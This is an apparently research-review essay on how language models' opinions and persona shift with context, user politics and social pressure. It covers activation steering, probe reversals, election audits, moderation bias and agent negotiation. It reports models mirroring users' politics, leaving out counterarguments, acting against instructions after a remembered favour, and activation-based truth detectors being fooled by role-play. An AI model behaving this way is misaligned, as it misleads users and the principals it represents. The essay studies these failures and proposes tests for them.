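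Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a malicious character, without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the settings by comparing results on these same measures, so the trade-off might be a little worse on new ones. None of the four tests covers fiction or role-play. Requests for a distinctive authorial voice were among the messages that caused drift, so a model that can't leave the Assistant's end of the axis may write duller characters. The threshold is close to the average score of default replies, so capping probably alters many answers that had nothing wrong with them.

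The drawback looks larger outside English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B and compared the resulting axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two independent runs in English had a similarity of 0.969. The Spanish axis had a similarity of 0.911 to the English axis, and the Swahili axis only 0.378. Two runs in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886, so noise doesn't account for most of the difference between Swahili and English.

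The model's average default activations fell below the English threshold in all 30 other languages, so a cap calibrated in English would change its ordinary replies in all of them, most of all in languages with little text online. Yoo and colleagues used machine translations that no human had checked, and they tested capping thresholds without running the capped model. Still, if post-training settles a model on one character, that character is only partly the same in Swahili as in English.

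Long sessions may also move models away from the Assistant persona in kinds of work where Lu and colleagues found it stable. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the context of a real coding session at several points, gave each copy to models, and asked them unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. They compared the replies with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the replies were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session. Models that had disclaimed any preference after the filler might choose Python after the real session and explain why.

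Lu and colleagues recorded activations during short coding conversations, while Ding and colleagues judged the wording of answers to personal questions after a session of thousands of steps. Much of the drift that Ding and colleagues found had appeared by their earliest measurement, and material from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the session's length and particular history matter less than one might expect.

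A short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed it the expected kind of reply restored the default manner in nearly all the models tested. Control exchanges suggest that part of this effect came from the interruption itself. A model's refusal to state a preference in a fresh conversation doesn't predict what it will say after an afternoon's work, which is a problem for research on opinions.

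### Directions that reverse

If models represent facts consistently, a researcher might hope to use a model's activations, rather than what it says, to read what it holds true. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how far such readings can be trusted. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each followed by the right or wrong answer, and used logistic regression to find a direction in the model's activations that separated right answers from wrong ones.

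First they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The direction reversed too, so that wrong answers now scored as factual. It had evidently been tracking which answer was expected. The researchers then included opposite-day examples when fitting the direction, which forced it to sort answers correctly whether or not the model was supposed to reverse them. They measured how well it did so in other contexts with

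margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

where φ is the score an answer gets on the direction and the sum runs over all the questions q. A negative margin means that the direction has reversed.

They inserted two existing conversations into Gemma's context as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way (see the table of correct answers).

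| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The consciousness results depend on counting "no" as the factual answer to questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences. Some philosophers would dispute that answer, so the chakra conversation is better evidence.

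Other experiments suggest that the reversal comes from the role the model is playing, not from a lasting change of belief. In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. Two science-fiction stories, one about a language model that becomes conscious and one about a civilisation inside the sun, had much less effect, even though they also put unusual claims into the context. This is apparently because the model was only narrating. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma than in the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version showed hardly any. If larger models had firmer views of their own, we might have expected them to show weaker reversals than smaller ones.

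Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and they measured activations after the answer was in the text, so they can't tell whether the direction helps produce answers. Still, a "lie detector" built on such a direction could label a false statement about chakras as factual because the conversation had changed since the direction was fitted.

Nobody can label the right answer to a contested question such as euthanasia, so a researcher would have to fit the direction either to settled facts, and hope that it carries over, or to the model's own answers. A direction fitted to the model's answers captures what the model favours in the contexts used for fitting, and the researcher would still have to show that it means the same thing in other contexts.

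### One scale for different characters

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran that kind of check with preferences between tasks. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to do, fitted utilities to the choices, and found a direction w that predicts a task's utility from the activations x:

predicted utility = w · x + b

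The direction's predictions for new tasks correlated at 0.87 with the fitted utilities of Gemma's default Assistant. The researchers then prompted Gemma to play other characters and applied the same direction. The strongest test was an evil character, whose utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15. The direction's predictions correlated with the evil character's choices at 0.24. This correlation is weak, but it should have been slightly negative if the direction represented only the Assistant's preferences.

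Steering had a much stronger effect. Adding the direction to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged across six characters. In open-ended conversation, the same steering made the evil character more evil but didn't make the Assistant evil. The direction seems to work like a scale that each character uses to rate its options, but it doesn't determine which options rate highly.

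The results for political statements were similar. Changing Qwen's prompted persona from Democrat to Republican swapped its scores for left-wing and right-wing statements. Gemma's scores for the two were far apart when it was prompted as a Democrat and almost equal when it was prompted as a Republican. This could be because Gemma leans left and the Republican prompt only cancelled out that lean.

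Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences towards which all the characters were pulled, as the shoggoth picture might suggest, and found no clear sign of one. Their results were less clear on the larger model, Qwen, where steering didn't control choices and a direction fitted to the default Assistant predicted essentially nothing about a version trained to be a sadist. Smaller networks might share one scale across characters to save space.

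### What would separate the explanations

The role-play account fits the effects of jokes, code and assigned ideologies very well, but it needs a further explanation for why models rank outcomes so similarly from one task to the next. Persona selection explains why models have a steady default and why they lose it when assigned a role. But answers also follow the user's politics even when the model has no assigned role, so this account must include deference to the user among the Assistant's own traits. The idea that models hold general values fits the orderly choices of larger models, but not the findings that models write no better for outcomes they rank highly and that their preferences reverse when the character changes.

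An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by using characters described without any mention of politics, such as a lighthouse keeper or a piano tuner. Researchers would have both a finished assistant and the same network before post-training play each character, ask about euthanasia, and record where the assistant's replies fall on the Assistant Axis.

If the role-play account is right, the keeper should hold much the same view in both networks, because the view comes from what people have written about such characters. Persona selection predicts that post-training shifts a character's answers towards the Assistant's view if the character is near the Assistant's end of the axis, and hardly shifts them if it is far away. General values would shift every character's answers in the same direction, however far the character is from the Assistant, and the shift would be larger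 in more capable models.

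## Audits and observation of systems in use

In most experiments on stated opinions, the researcher writes everything the model receives. In ChatGPT, the model also receives the product's own instructions, and it may receive web search results and details from the user's earlier conversations. Few users ask it to rate a proposition from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", as a researcher might, but some ask whom to vote for.

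In October 2026 TechCrunch reported a test in which the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Convovo queried the models through the developer interface (API) rather than through consumer products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI replied that the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Search may have contributed to the split, since Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers.

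Products also change while researchers study them. CyberScoop describes an election study in which Google AI gave written summaries in the first round. By the second round, it gave only links for election questions in incognito mode.

### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) therefore tested ChatGPT through users' own accounts. Its *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit with 160 participants in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The audit ran from 31 October to 3 November, just before the midterms. Participants told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers didn't pass this on to ChatGPT. A browser extension sent questions through each participant's account and recorded the replies. One question asked how the tariffs had affected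 the country. Another mentioned the user's cost of living and asked whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race.

The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told whether ChatGPT had used its memory.

The repeats control for sampling noise, which Geng and colleagues' before-and-after experiments did not. An answer with memory differed from one without it by roughly 0.1 points (0.12 standard deviations) more than two answers without memory differed from each other.

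The second answer with memory on is useful too. For one user and one question, let P be the slant of an answer with memory and N the slant of an answer without it. If the answers are independent draws,

E(P − N)² = (μP − μN)² + σP² + σN²

where μ is the average slant in each setting and σ² is the sampling noise. Two answers with memory differ by 2σP² on this measure, and two without it by 2σN². Subtracting half of each leaves (μP − μN)², the square of the shift that memory causes. With only one personalised answer, we couldn't tell a memory that changes ChatGPT's slant from one that just makes it more erratic. The 0.12 figure uses only the pair without memory as its baseline, so it may include some extra noise.

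The direction of the shift is better evidence. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, whereas erratic answers wouldn't favour either side. But the estimate is imprecise. CITP reports only that the p-value is below 0.05, and a result just under that threshold would have a confidence interval from about zero to 0.2.

CITP also says that personalised answers contain more partisan slant, but this doesn't quite follow from the 0.12 figure, which measures how far answers with memory are from answers without it. If ChatGPT's default answer leaned slightly Democratic, a small shift towards a Republican user's views would make the answer more balanced.

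The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. Chatbots in a Spanish study also mostly avoided recommending a party, although Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference (Catalan News, *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election*, 2026). But *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes chatbots recommending candidates to American voters.

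The researchers call their analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. Their summary reports no substantial differences in sources or tone. However, answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage from the post quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026). The comparison could understate personalisation, because a model can often see the user's full name and approximate location even with memory off.

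### Whether a tenth of a standard deviation matters

By CITP's conversion, 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points on the seven-point scale, roughly the average change if one answer in twelve moved by a single point. If slant follows a bell curve, an answer with memory would favour the user's party more than one without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect, a difference few readers would notice.

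Many people read such answers, however. CITP cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was worded. The importance of a small shift also depends on how many readers change their vote when an answer's slant moves by a tenth of a point, which the audit didn't measure. CITP does cite experiments in which conversations with chatbots swayed people's political opinions.

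Democrats got slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans slightly more Republican ones, so any effects on the vote would tend to offset each other, unlike the effects of an equally small lean towards one party in every account. But personalisation makes the answers the two groups read differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, which may harden people's views even if it changes no election result.

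An average can also hide large differences between users. The average shift would be 0.10 if every user's answers shifted by 0.10, but also if one user in twenty got a shift of 2 and everyone else got none. The second case is more worrying because a few people would get heavily one-sided answers, probably every time they asked.

### One issue in 77 writing tasks

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, left memory out but used 77 writing tasks adapted from real user requests, such as a tweet, a press release or a speech. Before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026, they gathered 107 policy propositions, 97 of them from popular quizzes that match voters with parties, and combined each with every task. They wrote three versions of each combination, one neutral, one calling the policy a good idea and one calling it a bad idea.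 With six models, that made 148,302 prompts, which the researchers sent through an API. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each response as only for, mostly for, neutral, mostly against, only against or a refusal. The researchers had not yet finished checking these labels against human judgements.

The headline of Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), summarises the average results. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions, and GPT mostly wrote balanced texts. Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), it scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03.

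The paper also reports how much the answers varied between tasks. For GPT, one type of answer made up at least half the texts on 84 of the 107 issues, and on 77 of those the type was neutral. DeepSeek and Claude were this consistent on fewer than half the issues (49 and 52). Grok's 77 texts on introducing a third legal gender comprised 12 in favour, 25 neutral, 37 against and 3 refusals, so someone who asked for a single text could have received any of these. Its average of −0.46 on the issue, which suggests mild opposition, doesn't show that spread.

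Bruinsma and colleagues don't estimate in which direction each kind of task shifts a model's answers. They also collected only one answer per prompt, at a temperature of zero, so a difference between a tweet and a speech might come from the genre or just from the wording of the request. Their results show that answers vary across tasks, but not whether the variation is regular enough to count as conditional dispositions.

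I would be careful with "the middle" too.

The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites an argument in favour. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue in the neutral version. The five models other than Grok leaned towards both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals appeal to opposite sides of Swedish politics. Agreeing with everything can therefore put a model in the political middle, as it did with Llama 3.1 8B in Soares and colleagues' study. Grok opposed the first proposal and supported the second, so its lean is harder to explain as a habit of agreeing.

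The comparison with parties has a similar weakness. The researchers coded each party's position on an issue as −2, −1, +1 or +2, and averaged the distance between model and party across issues. A model that scored zero on every issue would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party with the fewest strong positions (−2 or +2). All the measured distances fall between 1.45 and 1.92. The Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

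Explicit instructions had a much clearer effect. Models wrote supportive texts for 83% to 93% of the positive prompts and opposing texts for 97% to 99% of the negative ones, so users could usually get the side they asked for on a Swedish issue, whatever the model's default.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a site like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. It let researchers check whether the conformity found in experiments also appears in groups that no experimenter has set up.

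Many agents have a profile describing their persona. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents wrote about subjects that matched their profiles by scoring how similar the texts were in meaning. For comparison, they paired profiles at random with other agents' posts and comments, and set a threshold that only 5% of these pairs exceeded. When profiles were paired with the agents' own writing, 5.83% of posts and 11.03% of comments exceeded it, so posts matched their author's profile hardly more often than chance. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile.

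Studies disagree about whether upvotes change what agents write. Feng and colleagues compared 9,214 agents' posts before and after each agent's most upvoted post. Average similarity to the persona fell from 0.345 to 0.256, which they interpret as drift caused by social reward. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, instead took ten of an agent's posts at a time, picked out the most and least popular, and checked which group the next ten resembled more. With d for the distance in meaning between two sets of posts, their measure is

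net progress = [d(next, unpopular) − d(current, unpopular)] − [d(next, popular) − d(current, popular)]

If an agent's distance from its unpopular posts rises from 0.30 to 0.32 and its distance from its popular ones falls from 0.30 to 0.25, its net progress is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. The actual values of net progress centred on zero, and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes among the posts.

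The shuffled comparison makes this the stronger test, because it keeps every other change in an agent's writing and breaks only the link with votes. A before-and-after comparison picks up anything that changes over time. On 9 February, for instance, 96% of Moltbook posts were snippets of code for minting a digital token. An agent that joined in after its most popular post would appear to abandon its persona because of the upvotes. The similarity scores are also puzzling. Both averages are below 0.49, the median for random pairs in Feng and colleagues' other analysis, though that analysis covered a different set of agents and included comments.

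Li, Li and Zhou also looked for influence between agents by comparing the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The agent's posts moved no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day. They attribute this inertia to the agent's underlying model or initial prompt.

That doesn't show that the agents held firm opinions. The measure mostly captures subject matter, so an agent that kept writing about AI rights but switched sides might appear to have barely changed. The agents also had little chance to be influenced by others' responses, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads and 97.3% of comments got no upvotes.

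### How much of Moltbook comes from people

A person has to install the Moltbook software for an agent and verify the account by email and a post on X. After that, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, typically fetches a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follows it. When the platform changed hard rules, such as limits on how often agents could post, the agents' behaviour changed at once. Agents ignored gentler advice, such as a suggestion to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Much of what looks like social behaviour is therefore a response to instructions that people wrote.

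People may also have directed individual posts. Feng and colleagues cite *The Moltbook Illusion*, in which Ning Li used the timing of activity to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour and concluded that people had started many of the viral phenomena.

Human involvement could explain the apparent drift after upvotes even if the upvotes had no effect. Suppose an owner writes a persona, then prompts the agent to produce a witty post that fits it. The post does well, the owner loses interest, and the agent goes back to its checklist. Its later posts will match the persona less. Human involvement could also hide real influence between agents if scripted posts far outnumber the few exchanges in which one agent responds to another. Moltbook is good evidence of how agents behave under this mixture of owners, checklists and scripts, but poor evidence of how they would behave if left alone.

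### Why effects look smaller in use

The studies in this table measured different things, so only a rough comparison is possible.

| Study | What might sway the model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | One sentence giving the user's political side | Ratings of political statements | All 21 models moved towards the user |
| Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | A role with a reason to please a senior | Whether public and off-the-record decisions differed | 39.9% of turns, up from 2.8% |
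| CITP | Whatever ChatGPT remembered | Slant of whole answers | About 0.1 points on a seven-point scale |
| Li, Li and Zhou | Upvotes, and posts the agent had commented on | Meaning of later posts | No measurable change |

Part of the difference is the strength of the manipulation. A sentence just before a political question saying that the user is right-wing is a strong cue, whereas ChatGPT's memory of a real user may be mostly about unrelated things, such as recipes and spreadsheets. If memory indicated the party of one user in ten, and those users' answers moved by a full point, the average shift would be 0.1 points. That would fit the Princeton result despite the large effect on those users.

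Experiments can also use invented users with much clearer politics. Lazovich told GPT-3.5 the user's political affiliation before asking about public figures, and the model tended to make more positive statements about figures on the left when the user was described as left-leaning. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) created two political personas and a neutral one to study memory and custom instructions, both features of the real ChatGPT product.

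Measurement can shrink an effect further. A model that would change its rating of a statement may still present both sides in a full answer and change only the emphasis. Random errors by the judges also spread out the scores, which makes a shift look smaller in standard deviations. If the ratings have reliability r, the observed shift is the true one multiplied by √r. With r = 0.5, a true shift of 0.14 standard deviations would appear as 0.10.

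GPT named a Democrat in 97% of Convovo's tests, whereas ChatGPT made a recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers in the Princeton study. Product safeguards, such as ChatGPT's built-in instructions, probably matter, but this difference is weaker evidence for them than it looks, because Convovo's prompt demanded a name and the Princeton questions didn't. Sending Convovo's prompt through people's ChatGPT accounts, and the Princeton questions through the API, would separate the effect of the product from the effect of the prompt.

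A user can also recreate the laboratory condition by telling ChatGPT which party they support and insisting on a one-word answer. None of the questions that CITP quotes does this, so the small average shift is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would answer such a user.

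## What this means for models that advise, moderate, represent and deliberate

Which of a model's answers should stay constant depends on what people use it for. A human speechwriter's job can include arguing both for and against a wealth tax, but a financial adviser who argues for it to one client and against it to another because they vote for different parties is misleading at least one of them.

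### Which changes are acceptable

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether the city should cap rents. The assistant can answer more gently than it would for an economics student, and say more about existing leases. If the tenant asks for a speech in favour of a cap, a one-sided text is fine, because the tenant knows what they asked for. It is a problem if the assistant tells the tenant that caps work and tells a landlord that they don't, and neither knows that the answer depended on who was asking.

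One way to judge a change in an assistant's answer is to imagine the assistant explaining what caused it. If the reason is "Your city already has a rent cap", it is relevant and the tenant can check it. Most people would stop relying on the answer if the reason were "You mentioned voting for the Greens".

Mirroring also gives people false confidence. Part of the tenant's question is factual, such as whether a cap would reduce the number of homes to let. Suppose the tenant is 60% sure that it wouldn't, and thinks the assistant gets such questions right 70% of the time. If the assistant agrees, the tenant's odds should rise from 1.5 to

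1.5 × 0.7/0.3 = 3.5

which is 78% confidence. But an assistant that agrees with everyone has given the tenant no information, and the tenant should still be 60% sure. Nobody can tell the two assistants apart from one conversation, because they give the same reply.

Changes of emphasis are harder to judge. A tenant and a landlord need different details, and a model can reasonably choose examples to suit each, but both need to hear the strongest objection to whatever the reply favours. If the model leaves out the main counterargument because of the user's politics, it has changed the substance of its answer, even if every sentence in the reply is true.

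### The case against firm opinions

One objection to a model forming a view on rent caps and giving it to everyone is the number of people who would hear it. Suppose 10,000 human advisers each have 1,000 clients and each persuade 1% of them, or ten people, to take the adviser's side. If the advisers' sides are random, most of these effects cancel out, and the typical net effect is 10 × √10,000 = 1,000 people. A single model that persuades 1% of the same 10 million clients moves 100,000 of them in one direction. Real advisers read the same newspapers and belong to the same parties, so their effects cancel less completely, but the difference would still be large.

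The other objection is that on many contested questions there is no expert answer to pass on. Two people can agree on every fact about euthanasia and still disagree, because one cares more about relieving suffering and the other about protecting vulnerable patients. A model's verdict would only show them how the model weighs those concerns. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy and wants its models to help people explore a question without steering their conclusions.

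But somebody has to decide which questions count as contested. Under that edition, a model should set out the laws, norms and cultural perspectives on euthanasia without taking a stance, but should clearly state that slavery is wrong. Few people would object to either, though many would disagree about how to classify abortion or factory farming. OpenAI also accepts that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is a kind of agenda, because it implicitly endorses the status quo.

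Neither objection is an argument for erratic answers. People who rely on a model need it to behave consistently more than they need it to have a view. A model that always sets out both sides of the euthanasia debate states no opinion, but it can behave as consistently as one that always favours legalisation.

### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition on 29 October 2026, based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should still approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't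 assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

By this standard, the shift that Soares and colleagues found in all 21 of their models is a fault, because telling a model that the user identifies with the right is not a request for a right-wing answer.

The new edition also has guidance on how a model should use memories and past conversations to understand what people want, which is hard to combine with the rule on objectivity. If ChatGPT remembers that a user belongs to a trade union, it can reasonably pick an example from labour law, but it shouldn't be quicker to conclude that a strike is justified. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult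 cases.

The October 2025 edition shows how much variation OpenAI was willing to accept. It has two approved replies to a user who asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, and neither takes a side. In one, the model disclaims any opinion and offers to present different perspectives. In the other, it says it believes the topic is complex and summarises both sides.

If a user insists that the model choose, the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin and announce the result. A model that did this every time would pick each option about half the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol clearly wasn't flipping a coin when Convovo required it to choose a candidate, because it almost always named the Democrat.

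A developer can also set the viewpoint. Under the 2025 edition, a company could have the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the person using the company's app may not know. Someone who has read about the objective default may therefore not be getting it in that app. The same edition is stricter about ChatGPT, where third-party customisation mustn't introduce biases that could undermine users' ability to form their own opinions.

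Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Spec, and thinks the 2026 update may have widened the difference. The two approaches call for different tests. A tester can use OpenAI's rule against inferring a preferred perspective to choose which prompts to compare, such as the same question from a left-wing and a right-wing user. If the standard is good character, the tester first has to decide which differences between the two answers a person of good character would allow. That makes failures harder to prove, though good character may be a better guide in situations that the writers of the rules didn't anticipate.

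A model may not meet the standard set for it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Advisers

An adviser's answer should depend on the evidence and the facts of the user's case, but experiments have found that the user's party, mood and persistence can each change its substance. Models side with users who argue without asking for an opinion, and leave out criticism when a user is lonely.

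To test an adviser, researchers can write pairs of user descriptions that differ in one detail. The detail should be irrelevant to the advice in some pairs, such as how the user votes, and relevant in others, such as whether the city already has a rent cap. A model that never changes its answer would do well only on the pairs where the detail is irrelevant. The judges should also record whether each reply includes the main objection to the position it favours, because an adviser can mislead by leaving it out even if it never reverses its answer.

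### Moderators

A moderator deciding whether posts break a platform's rules should apply one standard, so that the same insult gets the same decision whichever party it targets. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving a model a persona in the prompt changes the standard it applies. Six open models took the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented characters. The researchers then picked the most extreme characters for each model and had the model judge posts or memes in those roles.

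Llama 3.1 70B judged 10,000 text posts about as accurately with a persona (78.3% correct on average) as without one (78.0%). But it flagged 36.7% of the posts as hate speech when playing characters from the libertarian left, compared with 31.5% when playing characters from the authoritarian right. Based on the reported rates, the libertarian-left characters caught about 210 more hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless ones. These differences largely cancel in the accuracy score, leaving a gap of one percentage point. A platform that checked only accuracy wouldn't notice that more than 500 decisions depended on the persona.

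The effect was more partisan when the posts were about politics. Civelli and colleagues used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all labeled hateful in the dataset. The table shows how many of them Llama 3.1 70B flagged.

| Target of the post | Flagged by left-wing characters | Flagged by right-wing characters |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
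| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

Left-wing characters flagged attacks on Democrats 9 percentage points more often than attacks on Republicans, while right-wing characters flagged attacks on Democrats 19 points less often. Neither gap proves bias by itself, because the attacks on one party may have been nastier than those on the other. But both sets of characters judged the same posts, so the 28-point difference between the gaps must come from the personas. The same difference is 12 points for Qwen 2.5 32B and only 3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The small Llama flagged more posts of every kind when it played someone on the left, whereas the larger Llama flagged attacks on its character's own side more often, perhaps because it is better at playing a partisan.

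On 96.4% of the political posts in the study, at least one of Llama 70B's 400 characters disagreed with the others. This is less alarming than it seems, because with that many characters it would happen on 98% of posts even if each one departed from the majority only 1% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a more informative measure of agreement. On these posts, it averaged 0.58 within ideological groups and 0.41 between them.

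The researchers chose extreme characters, such as a Marxist, to make any effect easier to see, but few platforms would give a moderator a character like that. Every political post in the experiment was hateful, so it also can't show whether models with partisan characters wrongly flag harmless posts about the other side. But it does show that a platform should check what else changes when it gives its moderator a personality.

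A platform can test its own moderator by preparing each post in two versions that differ only in the target. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model flags only the attack on Democrats, and c the number in which it flags only the attack on Republicans. If the model favours neither party,

(b − c)² / (b + c)

will exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. Suppose a model gives different decisions on 40 of 500 pairs. If 20 go each way, the result is 0, and the model is inconsistent on 8% of pairs but shows no sign of favouring a party. If 35 go one way and 5 the other, the result is 22.5, which is strong evidence of bias. People should check the pairs first, because some insults mean something different when the target changes.

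### Representatives

A model that represents someone should hold that person's position even when doing so is awkward. Suppose a tenants' association authorises a model to negotiate with a landlord's agent and accept a rent rise of up to 3%. The model should refuse 5% even if the agent mentions how quickly the landlord mended the boiler last winter. It should also accept 2.5%, because a representative that rejects every offer is no use to the association.

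Social pressure can undermine this kind of stability. In the committee and coalition scenarios that Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues tested, a past favour led some models to vote publicly against the position in their instructions. A rule about whose instructions count wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, quoted text and the output of software tools carry no authority, so a model that received the agent's demand that way should treat it as information. But a reminder about the boiler works by making refusal seem ungrateful, and it contains no instruction for the rule to exclude.

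The association could run the same negotiation many times, with and without the reminder, and count how often the model goes above the 3% limit. If the model exceeded the limit in 3% of negotiations, the chance of seeing no breaches in 100 runs would still be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A model with no breaches in 100 runs might therefore exceed its authority in 30 of the next 1,000 negotiations. It would take about 300 runs without a breach to bring that figure down to 10.

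A simpler safeguard for a numerical limit is to have ordinary software block any agreement above 3%. That won't work for a mandate such as "protect the tenants' interests", so the association has to rely on the model's judgement and review the concessions it made.

### Members of a group

A committee gains from having several members only if they judge separately. If five members are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If four of them copy whoever speaks first, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single member. Five copies of one model may do little better than one copy, even if none has access to the others' votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

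A panel of five copies of one model can mislead readers, even on a contested question with no right answer. If the panel reports unanimous support for a new road, it may be repeating that model's lean five times, but readers will think five panelists assessed the case independently. Using models from different developers helps only if their leans differ, and nearly all the models that Soares and colleagues tested leaned left by default.

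Each member should therefore record a vote before seeing anyone else's. The organisers can then show it the other votes, with the reasons in half the runs and without them in the other half. A member that changes its vote as often without reasons as with them is probably just following the group. A group's report should include both the first and final votes, so readers can see how much of the agreement arose during discussion. The organisers can also include questions with known answers to check whether members that change their votes are correcting mistakes or adopting them.

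### Which remedies have evidence behind them

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a clear public framework for how models should behave, and links it to the goal of making AI that more people can understand and help shape. A public rule lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developer intended. Without one, a developer could describe an answer that follows the user's politics as personalisation. But publishing a rule isn't evidence that a model follows it.

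Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, propose building social agents around a detailed description of their role. They argue that a label such as "caregiver" is too vague to guide trade-offs, and that a list of rules covers obligations but gives little guidance in open-ended situations. Their description has a Persona Core, which holds the stable parts such as values, boundaries and long-term commitments, and a Persona State, which holds what changes, such as current priorities and the state of relationships. Software outside the model stores the changing information and adds an up-to-date selection to the prompt each time the agent deliberates.

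For the tenants' representative, the 3% limit would go in the Core and the landlord's help with the boiler in the State. The separation is sensible, but the designer would still have to make sure that the Core overrides the State when they conflict, because a remembered favour is the kind of information that swayed models in experiments.

The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment. Gürcan and Challenger recognise that agents with such descriptions may still drift or reproduce biases in the description, and they suggest comparing agents given full descriptions with agents given only role labels. There is some reason for caution, because Kocielnik and colleagues found that assigned characters made models' self-descriptions more stable but no better at predicting behaviour. Civelli and colleagues' results suggest that a moderator's description should contain the platform's rules and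 leave out personality, but a description for a representative or a companion may need to include more.

Testing a model in its deployment context has the best support. In Trhlik and colleagues' control runs, changing the task altered a model's rankings far more often than rewording the instructions did. A developer who tests a dozen wordings of a survey question could therefore miss the larger effect of changing the task.

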